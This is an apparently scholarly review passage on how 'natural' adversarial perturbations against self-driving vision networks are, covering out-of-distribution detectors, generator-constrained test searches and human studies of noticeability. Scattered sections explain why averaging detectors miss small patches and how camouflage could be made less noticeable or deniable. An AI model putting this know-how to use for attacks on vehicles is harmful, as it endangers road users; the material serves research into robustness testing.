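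The alterations were also easier for the detector to catch because darkness and fog change most of the frame. None of the runs included a patch. SelfOracle is several years old and newer detectors may do better, but any detector that averages over the whole frame has trouble detecting small perturbations.

The driving network's own uncertainty can also serve as a warning signal. In their work with the small-scale car, Stocco and colleagues measured it by leaving dropout switched on while the car drove. Dropout disables random parts of a network, so the same image produces slightly different steering angles each time, and the variance of those angles measures the network's uncertainty. They used 64 repetitions in the simulator and 16 on the physical car, and found that uncertainty measured in simulation could halve the number of physical tests needed. This signal depends on how the driving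 network processes the image, which answers part of von Stein's objection to pixel errors. But it doesn't measure distance from the training data, and a perturbation could make the network steer wrongly with low uncertainty.

### A small patch in a large frame

Suppose a patch covers 2% of the frame, about as much as the billboard in von Stein's tests, and the autoencoder copies it so badly that its error is ten times the usual. If the rest of the frame has the usual error, the frame's average is

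0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18

times the usual, an increase of only 18%. On SelfOracle's Gamma curve for the DAVE-2 images, the standard deviation is 26% of the average, so the patch changes the score by less than ordinary frames differ from one another. If it raised the error of every frame by 18%, the share of frames above the 1% threshold would rise only to about 6%.

To raise an average frame to that threshold, the error within the patch would have to be about 36 times the average. This is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, because the squared error then cannot exceed 1, which is about 26 times the average of 0.038. The patch could push such a frame over the threshold only by also making the autoencoder reconstruct the rest of the scene less accurately.

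One remedy is to score small areas separately, but this creates more chances for false alarms. If the program divides the frame into 50 tiles of 2% each, a patch that fills one tile raises that tile's error tenfold. However, if each tile had a 1% false-alarm rate and the tiles' errors were independent, about 40% of ordinary frames would contain at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate at 1% per frame would require a rate of about 0.02% per tile, and therefore a much higher threshold.

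Averaging over time dilutes brief perturbations in the same way. A road sign that flashes on a billboard for 125 milliseconds would appear in at most two frames at the simulator's rate of 10 to 12 frames a second. If the detector averaged over ten frames, the sign's effect on the score would shrink to a fifth or less.

### Distance between codes

A perturbed image can also be unusual in a way that the autoencoder reproduces well. If the training images include a few snowy roads, the autoencoder may have learned to reproduce snow accurately, so that a new snowy image has a small reconstruction error even though such scenes are rare. The image's code should still lie away from most of the training codes. A tester can measure this by encoding the training images and the new image, then averaging the distances from the new code to the nearest training codes.

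DeepRoad uses a similar method, but it replaces the autoencoder's codes with features from VGG19, a network trained to classify photographs, and reduces each image's features to three numbers. SelfOracle's developers rebuilt it and scored each image by its average distance to the nearest 500 of 3,000 training images. Their version predicted fewer than half as many failures as the variational autoencoder at a similar rate of false alarms. Three numbers may have been too few to describe a road scene, so the result doesn't rule out code distance in general.

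A more basic weakness of the method is that the encoder assigns every image a code, and training does nothing to keep the codes of images unlike the training data away from those of training images. A kitchen image might receive the code of an ordinary junction, and the decoder would then reconstruct a junction. The distance between codes would be small but the reconstruction error would be large, so it makes sense to use both measures.

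Distance from the centre of the code space is a simpler measure, but it can be misleading. When a program draws each of a code's 512 numbers from a standard bell curve, almost every code lies about √512, or 23, from the centre. Probability density is highest at the centre, yet practically no codes fall near it. A code can therefore be unusual because it is too close to the centre or too far from it.

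### Likelihood models and foreign images

The density definition requires p(x), which some generative models estimate directly. PixelCNN++ does so by predicting each pixel from the ones before it, and a flow model by turning the image into a code through exactly reversible steps. An image could then be called in distribution if such a model gives it a high enough density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that the likelihood a generative model assigns to an image can be a very poor measure of how far the image lies from the training data. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can assign higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. They concluded that comparing likelihoods alone "cannot identify the training set or inputs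 like it". The models seemed to capture low-level statistics more than the content of the images. For one class of flow models, their analysis showed that the problem with these two datasets would persist for any parameter values.

If driving images behave the same way, a frame of nearly uniform fog could receive a higher density than a clear street full of detail, even if the training data contained no fog. Dola and colleagues knew of this failure and chose their two digit datasets because it doesn't occur with them. Their results therefore don't show that DAIV would work on road scenes.

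This is partly because the most probable image need not look like a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who tosses the coin will almost certainly get a number of heads closer to 60. Typical sequences have a probability near the average for the process, so one with a probability far above that average is as suspicious as one far below it.

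*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) turns this idea into a test that rejects a small batch of images if its average likelihood is too far above or below the training set's. The test still failed for some pairs of datasets. For a flow model trained on faces, CIFAR photographs scored as more typical than new faces, so no threshold could reject the photographs and still accept the faces. Likelihoods from a variational autoencoder and a PixelCNN overlapped less, which suggests that the choice of model matters as well as the data.

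### Comparing whole sets of images

Sometimes a tester wants to know whether a method produces natural images in general. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance, which is also what Hendrycks and colleagues used to compare their photographs with ordinary test images. The program passes each set of images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the activations of a late layer, usually 2,048 numbers per image. It summarises each set by the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. The distance between sets 1 and 2 is then

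FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

The measure needs thousands of images for a stable estimate and can't be applied to a single frame. A few very unnatural images among many natural ones may also barely change it. For example, if a perturbation shifts a feature with a standard deviation of 1 by 3 in every image, the distance is 9, but if it shifts only one image in a hundred, the distance is about 0.003.

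A further problem for driving is that Inception was trained to recognise objects, so its features may barely register a slight bend in a lane line that would change a car's steering. Von Stein has the same concern about the inception score, a related measure that also relies on a learned network. A tester could use features from the driving network instead, but the distances would then not be comparable with published ones.

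### Searching only among images the model can draw

All these measures can score finished images, but DAIV can also guide the search for new ones. Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score to the quantity that a test generator maximises, and the generator then produced 5.6 times as many accepted images of handwritten digits. However, they used the same autoencoder to decide which images to accept, so the experiment could not reveal any images from outside the training distribution that the autoencoder scored too highly.

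Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, went further and left the search no way to produce anything else. They place a generator M, such as the decoder of a variational autoencoder, in front of the network f under test. The search then looks for a code z instead of an image:

find z with |zᵢ| ≤ c for every i, such that f(M(z)) violates a stated property

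Every failure the method finds is an image that M can generate, so the failures lie near the training data. But each is a new image rather than a change to a given one, so the method doesn't by itself produce a perturbation.

Toledo and colleagues tested their method on DroNet, a network that steers a drone from black-and-white images of 200 × 200 pixels and also estimates the probability of a collision. The training images show roads, trees and horizons much like those a car's camera records. They stated ten properties, each of which limits how sharply the drone may turn when the estimated collision probability is in a certain range. They ran a standard gradient search five times on each property, for 50 runs in all.

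| Generator | Searches that found a violation | Properties violated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 10 of 10 |
| Variational autoencoder | 28 of 50 | 6 of 10 |
| Generative adversarial network | 9 of 50 | 2 of 10 |

Without a generator, the images that violated the properties looked like random noise. With the autoencoder, they were blurry but showed recognisable roads, trees and horizons. The generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, gave sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features. DroNet fails on some images that resemble its training data, but the search found these failures much less often than failures on noise. The difference between 28 and 9 also shows how much the result depends on the generator.

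To check that images found with a generator were closer to the training data than those found without one, Toledo and colleagues used a separate autoencoder to copy each image 100 times and averaged the similarity between the image and its copies. Every image found without a generator scored 0.11 or lower, and every image found with one scored 0.42 or higher. This is strong evidence that the noise images lie far from the training data, but weaker evidence that the others lie close to it, because autoencoders can easily copy smooth, blurry pictures. In a similar test on pictures of clothing, the generated failures tended to score higher than real test pictures. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures came from the training distribution, but it may also mean that simpler pictures score higher.

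The limit c doesn't guarantee that an image is probable either. In the clothing test, the codes had two numbers and c was 3, so the allowed square contained over 99% of codes drawn from a standard normal distribution. With DroNet's 512 numbers, the same limit would contain only about 25% of them. The corners of the allowed region would lie three times as far from the centre as a typical code. The search therefore enforces a version of the manifold definition, not the density one.

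*VeriFlow* (2024) comes closer to the density definition by using a flow model, which lets a verification tool check only images above a chosen density. On images of digits, both tools tested finished within seconds. But flow models can give high densities to images that look nothing like the training data, so the region the tool checks may include such images.

Unlike a search, verification tools can also prove that no failure exists in the region they check. In the clothing test, one such tool produced 25 proofs once Toledo and colleagues had added a generator, though that generator was tiny. They did not run the verification tools on DroNet because the tools could not handle networks of that size. Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. If a generator of road scenes could not produce a snow-covered junction, a proof would not cover snow-covered junctions, even if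 a few were in the training data.

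## Natural as unlikely to be noticed by people

The noticeability criterion replaces the out-of-distribution detector with a person. A perturbation is natural if that person is unlikely to notice it as out of place. Researchers who show people altered images often ask a different question, such as whether a photograph looks real, and the same perturbation can pass one test and fail another.

### Four judgements about an altered image

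Someone looking at a perturbed image could make any of four judgements in its favour:

- **Indistinguishable:** they can't tell it from the original, even with both in front of them.
- **Unsuspicious:** they can see the altered part but take it for something ordinary.
- **Realistic-looking:** they believe that a camera recorded the scene as it appears.
- **Recognisable:** they can still say with confidence what the image shows, however odd it looks. Such an image is valid. (Dola and colleagues used that word for images that pass their detector.)

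The criterion uses the second judgement, which a change that people cannot detect in an ordinary scene also satisfies. Suppose a tester alters a street photograph in four ways. The first adds very faint noise to every pixel. The second fades and stains a stop sign so it looks weathered. The third replaces the picture on a billboard with a lurid advertisement that a real company has used. The fourth pastes a stop sign into the sky with a white box still around it.

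| Alteration | Indistinguishable | Unsuspicious | Realistic-looking | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel noise | Yes, if faint enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weathered sign | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless badly faded |
| Lurid advertisement | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Crude pasting | No | No | No | Yes |

Anyone can tell the weathered sign from the clean one side by side, but drivers pass weathered signs every day and have no reason to think about them. The advertisement is meant to catch the eye, so "noticing" has to mean thinking that something doesn't belong, not just looking at it. People who see the advertisement in a photograph might suspect editing because of the colours, although a camera could record that scene. The overturned lorry, by contrast, looks realistic but is conspicuous.

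*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers in a similar way. Some would need a change that nobody can detect, some need an input that looks real, and some only need to preserve the content. The paper's example of the last kind is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade a program that looks for copies. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate obvious cropping.

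Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, require two of the judgements at once. People must give the altered image x′ the same label as the original x, and must find it about as real:

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

R is a person's rating, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real", E is the average, and Δ is the difference the researchers will tolerate. They compare altered images with the kind of images the attacker started from, because old photographs can look odd even when unaltered. The same precaution makes sense in a driving simulator, where people might call every rendered road fake, so a tester should ask whether a perturbed frame seems more out of place than other frames do.

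### A probability that depends on the observer

People will disagree about whether a sign looks odd, and one person may answer differently on another day. Noticeability is therefore a probability with conditions attached:

N = P(notices something out of place | observer, task, viewing time, distance, warning)

Each condition can change N considerably. A sticker 5 centimetres wide spans about a tenth of a degree of a driver's view from 30 metres. At 30 miles an hour the car covers that distance in 2.2 seconds, and the driver spends most of that time watching the road. A pedestrian waiting to cross might look at the same sticker for half a minute from 3 metres, where it appears ten times as wide. A road worker who has come to clean the sign is looking for damage. An engineer reviewing footage after a crash knows that something went wrong, and can freeze a frame, enlarge it and compare it with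 last week's recording of the same place, so the engineer's second judgement comes close to the first.

Road-safety researchers have studied some of these conditions using hazards instead of perturbations. *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist* measured how long people need to view dashcam video to detect a hazard, excluding the time they take to react. Expectation also affects detection. People who search medical images or luggage miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* cites driving studies that found the same for road hazards. Hardly any driver expects an adversarial patch, so a laboratory test in which half the images contain one probably overstates how often drivers would notice it.

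### Hits, false alarms and d′

A tester needs two figures to judge whether people notice a perturbation. The hit rate, H, is the share of people who say that a perturbed sign looks out of place. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share who say the same of an ordinary sign. If both are 80%, people can't tell the two kinds of sign apart, even though H is high.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it, combines the two rates into a sensitivity index:

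d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. With 80% hits and 20% false alarms, d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68.

The formula follows from a simple model. An observer's impression of a sign's strangeness varies from one look to the next. These impressions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ordinary signs, and the same curve shifted up by d′ for perturbed signs. The observer objects whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off c. Then z(F) = −c and z(H) = d′ − c, so z(H) − z(F) = d′.

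| Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| 80% | 1% | 3.17 |
| 26% | 1% | 1.68 |

The observer in the last row is as sensitive as the one in the third but has a much higher cut-off, and so misses about three-quarters of the perturbed signs. This is why d′ can't replace N. A low N may mean that people can't see anything wrong, or that they can but need more evidence before they object. In the second case, a warning could quickly raise N.

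*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people saw examples of photographs with and without pixel noise, then judged whether photographs of birds contained it. They did poorly when the noise was weak, but spotted it over 80% of the time at 8/255, the limit that Bouzidi and colleagues used on driving images. Four in five photographs contained noise, and a participant who answered "perturbed" every time would have had a perfect hit rate. A hit rate of 80% would indicate good detection if the false-alarm rate was 20%, but rather poor detection if it was 60%.

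Showing that people can't notice a perturbation is harder than showing that they can. A study may find no significant difference between altered and unaltered images because it had too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the average ratings differ by more than a set margin and accepts the images as equivalent only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. They set the margin at 0.2 points and tested six attacks on ImageNet photographs, three that change colours and three that use image generators. Each of 346 people rated 50 altered and 50 unaltered images.

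All six attacks failed the test. The gap in average rating was 1.1 points for the least noticeable attack and 2.7 for the most noticeable. These attacks had to fool a network trained to resist pixel noise, which may have made them more conspicuous than usual. The raters also knew that some images were altered. Unaltered photographs scored between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the studies, but only 0.59 and 0.72 in the two where the altered images came closest to passing. Convincing alterations seem to have made people distrust the real photographs, an effect that could not have been detected without ratings of unaltered images.

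### The argument that attacks must go unnoticed

Von Stein's complaint that existing perturbations are easy to spot and dismantle implies an argument for the criterion. With its premises written out, it runs as follows:

1. A perturbation on the road does harm only while it stays in place and nobody overrides the car.
2. People will see it before it has done the harm the attacker wants.
3. People who notice something out of place will conclude that someone should remove it or take control of the car.
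4. They, or someone they tell, can do so in time.
5. A perturbation that people notice will therefore fail, so an attacker needs one they are unlikely to notice.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a single crash could put up a patch at night, minutes before the target arrives. The stop sign that Nassi and colleagues flashed on a digital billboard disappeared in less than a second, leaving nothing to remove. The third premise is doubtful too. People notice stickers, graffiti and ugly posters along roads and leave them alone, and few drivers who see a billboard covered in coloured squares will suspect that it targets a neural network.

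Even when people act on what they notice, they only shorten the time a patch stays up. If each passing driver has probability q of noticing the patch, reporting it and getting it removed, about 1/q cars will pass on average before it comes down. Suppose half of all drivers notice it, one in a thousand of those reports it, and half the reports lead to its removal. The patch then lasts for 4,000 cars. If only 5% of drivers noticed it, it would last for 40,000, so an attacker gains a lot by making it less noticeable. But because so few of the drivers who notice the patch report it, it would still last for 2,000 cars if every driver noticed it.

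False alarms would make reports less useful. If one billboard in 10,000 carried a patch, a million billboards would include 100 patches. An inspector who checked them all with the rates in the last row of the table (26% hits, 1% false alarms) would report 26 of the patches, along with about 10,000 harmless advertisements.

### Whether attackers need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. They discussed the altered stop sign at some length because so many papers had used it as motivation. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. These attacks take less skill than designing a subtle perturbation, and knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle. Self-driving cars already have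 to cope with signs that have blown down and with pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them.

A defender of the criterion can answer that it never required indistinguishability. Gilmer and colleagues find it plausible that some attackers must avoid suspicion, such as a group of banned people trying to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch the entrance. The guards don't know whose faces are on the list, so a disguise can make someone look like anybody as long as the guards don't notice it. A billboard is similar, since passers-by don't know what picture the advertiser ordered. This answer works less well for the stop sign, which Gilmer and colleagues think the attacker can modify in essentially any way.

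They also accept that a less distinguishable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Deniability depends more on whether an engineer reviewing the footage notices the attack than on whether the driver does. An engineer who sees a bag over a stop sign can explain the crash immediately, but a sign that merely looks weathered could lead investigators to blame the network. That would help an attacker who wants to discredit a manufacturer, but would matter very little to a vandal. The case for the criterion is therefore strongest for attacks that must stay in place for a long time or go undetected in an investigation, and weak for a single act of sabotage.

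### A driver with no time to act

Another objection to the fourth premise is that a driver may notice a perturbation but be unable to do anything about it. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* gives the average time between perceiving a hazard and starting to brake or steer as about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds, and notes that road designers allow 2.5 seconds. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 17 to 20 metres in the average time and then needs about 15 metres to stop. A driver who first noticed a hostile billboard from 30 metres away and braked would stop 2 to 5 metres beyond it.

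Most drivers wouldn't brake for an odd poster. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* explains that drivers have to see a hazard and judge how risky it is before they respond. In several studies it cites, novices saw hazards about as quickly as experienced drivers but took longer to respond after seeing them. An odd poster gives no hint that the car is about to swerve, so the driver reacts when the swerve begins, and would do so even if the poster had looked ordinary.

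The objection holds for the driver of the first car, but it is weaker for people who have more time, such as a resident who walks past the billboard every day or a road maintenance crew. If these people notice the perturbation, that may protect later cars. A tester who wants to know how long an attack would last should therefore measure noticeability for them. Measuring how often drivers take control in time is a better way to find out whether a supervising driver would prevent a crash.

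### Influence without noticing

A perturbation can affect what people think they see whether or not they notice it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. The participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had designed the perturbations to fool ten image classifiers whose input was blurred to imitate the human eye.

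These perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, four times the limit in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests. Elsayed and colleagues made them large enough to notice on the screen, to improve the chance of an effect, but small enough that people with unlimited time would still recognise the animal. The experiment therefore tested whether the perturbations influenced people, not whether people noticed them.

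Any added noise might cause mistakes, so the researchers used two controls. In the first, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its overall statistics but broke its match with the picture. People made more mistakes with the upright version. In the second, both labels were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes), people chose the label the picture was perturbed towards more often than chance. A general loss of image quality would not have favoured either label.

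*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) points out that such large perturbations might also hide parts of the picture that people need. Its experiments used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two perturbed versions of one picture and chose, for instance, the one that looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette.

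In one of these experiments, with 389 people and changes of only 2 levels, participants made the choice the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to design the perturbations made that choice 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable but very small, and detecting it required a forced choice between near-identical pictures. When participants classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

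Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate how a network will label many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, made easier by a short list of possible answers. Agreement dropped almost to chance when its experiments controlled for such factors. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an audience that misread two perturbed images the same way as a network, but the demonstration was informal and also limited the choice of labels.

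None of these experiments used moving road scenes, but their results still affect how a tester should question people about a perturbed road sign. After a glimpse, a person may misread the sign despite seeing the perturbation clearly, or read it correctly without noticing the perturbation, so the tester has to ask separately whether anything looked out of place.

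## What studies with human observers have measured

Researchers often call an attack natural or stealthy without testing whether other people agree. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 papers on attacks that use physical objects. Twenty of the papers claimed that the attack looked natural or would escape people's notice, and by the survey's count, 11 of those 20 ran no experiment to support the claim. The tables in the survey's supplementary materials, however, list no evaluation method for 13 of the 20.

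Only five of the 20 papers that make the claim tested it on people. In one of the five, participants just had to recognise the attacked object, which tests whether an image is valid, not whether anything looks out of place. The claim has become more common, appearing in 7 of the 22 surveyed papers from before 2020 and 13 of the 26 later ones.

### The Physical Attack Naturalness study

Li, Zhang and colleagues then compared five published attacks under the same conditions and released the results as the Physical Attack Naturalness dataset, or PAN. All five camouflage a car, covering its bodywork with a pattern that makes a network fail to recognise it. The researchers rendered a car in the CARLA simulator with seven finishes: the five attacks (CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS), a harmless painted picture, and no alteration at all. They combined these with two backgrounds, day and night,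 eight compass directions, four camera elevations and three distances:

7 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 2,688 images

The participants were 126 people recruited on a university campus, with an average age of 22. Each participant looked at an image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The screen then went dark, and the participant typed a rating from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Everyone rated 320 images in at most 35 minutes, which gave each image 15 ratings before exclusions. The average of an image's ratings is its mean opinion score.

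Clean cars scored 3.93 on average, and the most natural attack, MeshAdv, scored 2.77, a gap of 1.16 points. Fazlija and colleagues found a similar gap of 1.1 points for the least noticeable attack in their study of photographs. Their scale was equally wide, but they asked a different question about different pictures.

Even the clean cars were rated well below 5, perhaps because they were visibly computer graphics. Without their ratings for comparison, a reader might see that 2.77 is close to 3, which was labeled "fair", and conclude that the attack was passable.

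According to the supplementary materials, the researchers told participants to judge whether the picture was "natural and beautiful" in a physical-world setting, which mixes naturalness with beauty. A rusty van might get a low rating because it is ugly, even though no driver would find it unusual. Li, Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion on the comparison with clean cars. For the noticeability criterion, the cars with harmless painted pictures would be a closer comparison, since people sometimes see decorated cars and have no reason to suspect an attack.

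### How much the raters agreed

The raters often disagreed. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the images. It was 0.22 before they removed the 9.36% of scores that fitted worst with the rest, and 0.34 afterwards. Removing the scores that disagree most nearly always raises agreement, so 0.22 is probably the better guide to how much ordinary people differ.

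Averages are more dependable than single ratings. If r is the intraclass correlation for one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each image kept at least ten ratings. If the published reliabilities of 0.34 and 0.22 refer to single ratings, the mean of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.84 and 0.74, respectively. The mean opinion score is therefore reasonable for ranking images, but it predicts poorly what any one passer-by will think.

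The spread of ratings matters because noticeability is a probability, not an average opinion. An average score of 3 could mean that everyone found a car fairly natural, or that half the participants gave it 5 and the other half gave it 1. In the second case, an attacker should expect many passers-by to find the car very odd, and one of them may be enough to get it reported. The dataset includes the distribution of ratings for each image, so a tester can tell these cases apart.

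### Distance, light and angle

Changing the viewing conditions alone could raise naturalness ratings by up to 34.73%. Ratings were higher when the car was farther away and when the scene was brighter, and they also varied with the camera angle. The background made no significant difference. Three of the attacks hide their pattern in a picture chosen by the attacker. Switching to the picture that people found most natural, a cat, improved these attacks' ratings by only 5% to 8%.

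The effect of distance is unsurprising, since a pattern looks half as wide from 10 metres as from 5. The study tested no distance beyond 10 metres, which a car at 30 miles an hour covers in three-quarters of a second. Drivers usually follow from farther back, where the camouflage might look even more natural.

The effect of light is more surprising, because darkness should help hide a pattern. Participants may have found the night scenes less beautiful, so these ratings are not enough to conclude that an attacker should prefer daylight.

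It isn't clear which angle people found most natural. The paper gives it as a pitch of 0° and a yaw of 90°, but the camera settings listed in the supplementary materials include no pitch below 22.5°. The two documents also differ on whether there were eight pitch angles and four yaw angles or the reverse. If the list is right, every image showed the car from above, and a quarter showed it from directly overhead, where a drone might see it but another driver wouldn't. The classifier the researchers used to measure the attacks' strength failed to recognise even the clean cars from that angle.

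### Changes of ranking

A favourable view also raised the naturalness scores of some attacks more than others. UPC scored higher than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam scored higher at 10 metres and from some directions. A researcher who tested both attacks at a single distance could therefore find either one more natural, depending on the distance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that everyone use the same ten views, which they chose to reproduce the ranking in the full dataset. The views combine five directions with two steep camera angles, 67.5° and 90°, all at 5 metres in daylight. They dropped the other distances because they expected any distance to give an equal result, but this is hard to reconcile with their own finding that UPC and AdvCam swap ranks at 10 metres. The protocol would make new studies easier to compare with PAN, but close views from above poorly represent what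 people see on a road.

A smaller experiment tested whether a picture that looks natural by itself also looks natural on a car. Fourteen people compared ten pictures in pairs and chose the more natural one. A flower, a bird and a cat ranked highest. Another fourteen people chose which picture would look more natural attached to a car, and the cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu ranked highest. The second group only imagined the pictures on the car, but the result is still a reason not to call a patch natural just because it would look ordinary by itself.

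### What the eye tracker recorded

Participants gave lower ratings to attacked cars when their gaze was concentrated in a small area or stayed on the vehicle more. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers could make patterns look more natural by designing them to draw the gaze elsewhere.

The correlation doesn't establish that moving people's gaze away from an odd pattern would make it look less odd. The pattern may attract their gaze and separately cause them to give it a low rating. DAS is a partial test of the idea because it was designed to evade human attention. Eye tracking showed no distinctive difference between how people looked at DAS and how they looked at the other attacks.

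Participants in this experiment also had 2.5 seconds to look at a picture of a car with no other task, while a driver has to watch the road, other traffic and the mirrors, and may never look at the camouflaged car for that long. The gaze data describe how people inspect an attack when told to, so they can't be used to estimate how many drivers would look at it unprompted.

### Designers' own tests of camouflage

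The papers that introduced DAS and AdvCam, two of the attacks in PAN, had already reported surveys of how natural people found their images, with more favourable results than PAN's.

In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) present a camouflage method, DAS, that starts from a picture that suits a car, such as a smiling face, and preserves its outlines while optimising the pattern. They asked 106 people on a crowdsourcing site to score the naturalness of camouflaged cars from 1 to 10. They report the results as percentages, with 60.4% for DAS, 43.4% for MeshAdv, 40.6% for UPC and 39.6% for CAMOU. They interpret the 60.4% as the share of participants who found their camouflage natural-looking, but don't give the score at which a rating counted as natural.

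In PAN, MeshAdv scored higher than DAS. Three researchers worked on both papers, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the result. PAN retrained the attacks and used five different pictures for DAS, and either change could have affected the ranking. The DAS results also include no unaltered car, so even at face value they show only that people preferred DAS to three other attacks. In PAN, all the attacks scored far below the unaltered cars.

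Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested AdvCam, which gives a perturbation the colours and textures of a chosen picture. They altered photographs of dustbins, backpacks, cannons, jerseys and mailboxes, taking the texture from another photograph of the same kind of object. For comparison, they made some images with pixel noise of up to 16/255 and others with an undisguised patch. They showed the images one at a time to 130 people, who made 1,953 choices between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic".

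| Attack | Called natural and realistic |
|---|---|
| AdvCam | 80.7% ± 1.53 |
| Pixel noise | 77.3% ± 1.53 |
| Undisguised patch | 19.0% ± 1.68 |

The gap between AdvCam and pixel noise is small. If the ± figures are standard errors, as their size suggests, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as pixel noise. The gap between the open patch and either AdvCam or pixel noise is far too large to be due to chance.

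Participants judged the noisy photographs unnatural in about 23% of their choices. In the survey of bird photographs described earlier, participants who knew to look for noise detected noise half that size over 80% of the time. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the gap is wide enough that it is risky to quote a detection rate without saying what participants were asked.

Duan and colleagues report no results for unaltered photographs, so their study can't yield d′, the measure of how well people tell altered images from unaltered ones. People called 19.3% of the AdvCam images unnatural. If they had also called 19.3% of unaltered photographs unnatural, d′ would be 0 and the camouflage would be perfect by this measure. If they had called only 2% of them unnatural, d′ would be about 1.2. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities.

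AdvCam's success also depended on matching the pattern to the object, since a mailbox with another mailbox's texture still looks like a mailbox. In PAN, the patterns came from pictures such as a cat or Pikachu, and according to the supplementary materials, participants commented on how weirdly Pikachu was attached. Duan and colleagues also printed altered street signs with what looked like stains and wrote that people could hardly detect them, but their human study covered only the digital images.

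### Imitation wear on traffic signs

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) imitates damage that people already see on road signs. Its method, AdvWT, learns from photographs of damaged signs how to add rust, fading, dirt and peeling paint, then searches for damage that makes a network misread the sign. The resulting signs are close to the weathered stop sign, the earlier example of a visible but unsuspicious change.

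Thirty-two people rated ten groups of images from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic), with no time limit. Each group contained a real sign, an AdvWT sign and signs attacked with a simulated laser beam and a simulated shadow.

| Image | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 | 1.13 |
| AdvWT | 3.66 | 1.26 |
| Laser | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| Shadow | 1.66 | 1.03 |

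Because the study included real signs, it allows a rough estimate of d′, found by dividing the difference between the average ratings of real and altered signs by their typical standard deviation. This treats the ratings as normally distributed. The result is about 0.4 for AdvWT, 1.7 for the laser and 2.3 for the shadow. By this estimate, people could tell AdvWT signs from real ones, but not easily.

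Irshad and colleagues describe the AdvWT ratings as closely matching those of real signs, but their significance test doesn't establish this because it only checks for any difference among the four kinds of image. The 0.51-point gap is also more than twice the 0.2-point difference that Fazlija and colleagues would accept as equivalent on a scale of the same width.

The laser and shadow signs looked so unrealistic that they may have made the worn signs seem more realistic by contrast. However, 17 of the 32 participants had a background in computer vision and were probably better than most drivers at spotting a generated image. The paper describes the comparison image only as a real traffic sign. A real sign with natural damage would be the fairest comparison, since people might rate any damaged sign a little lower than a clean one.

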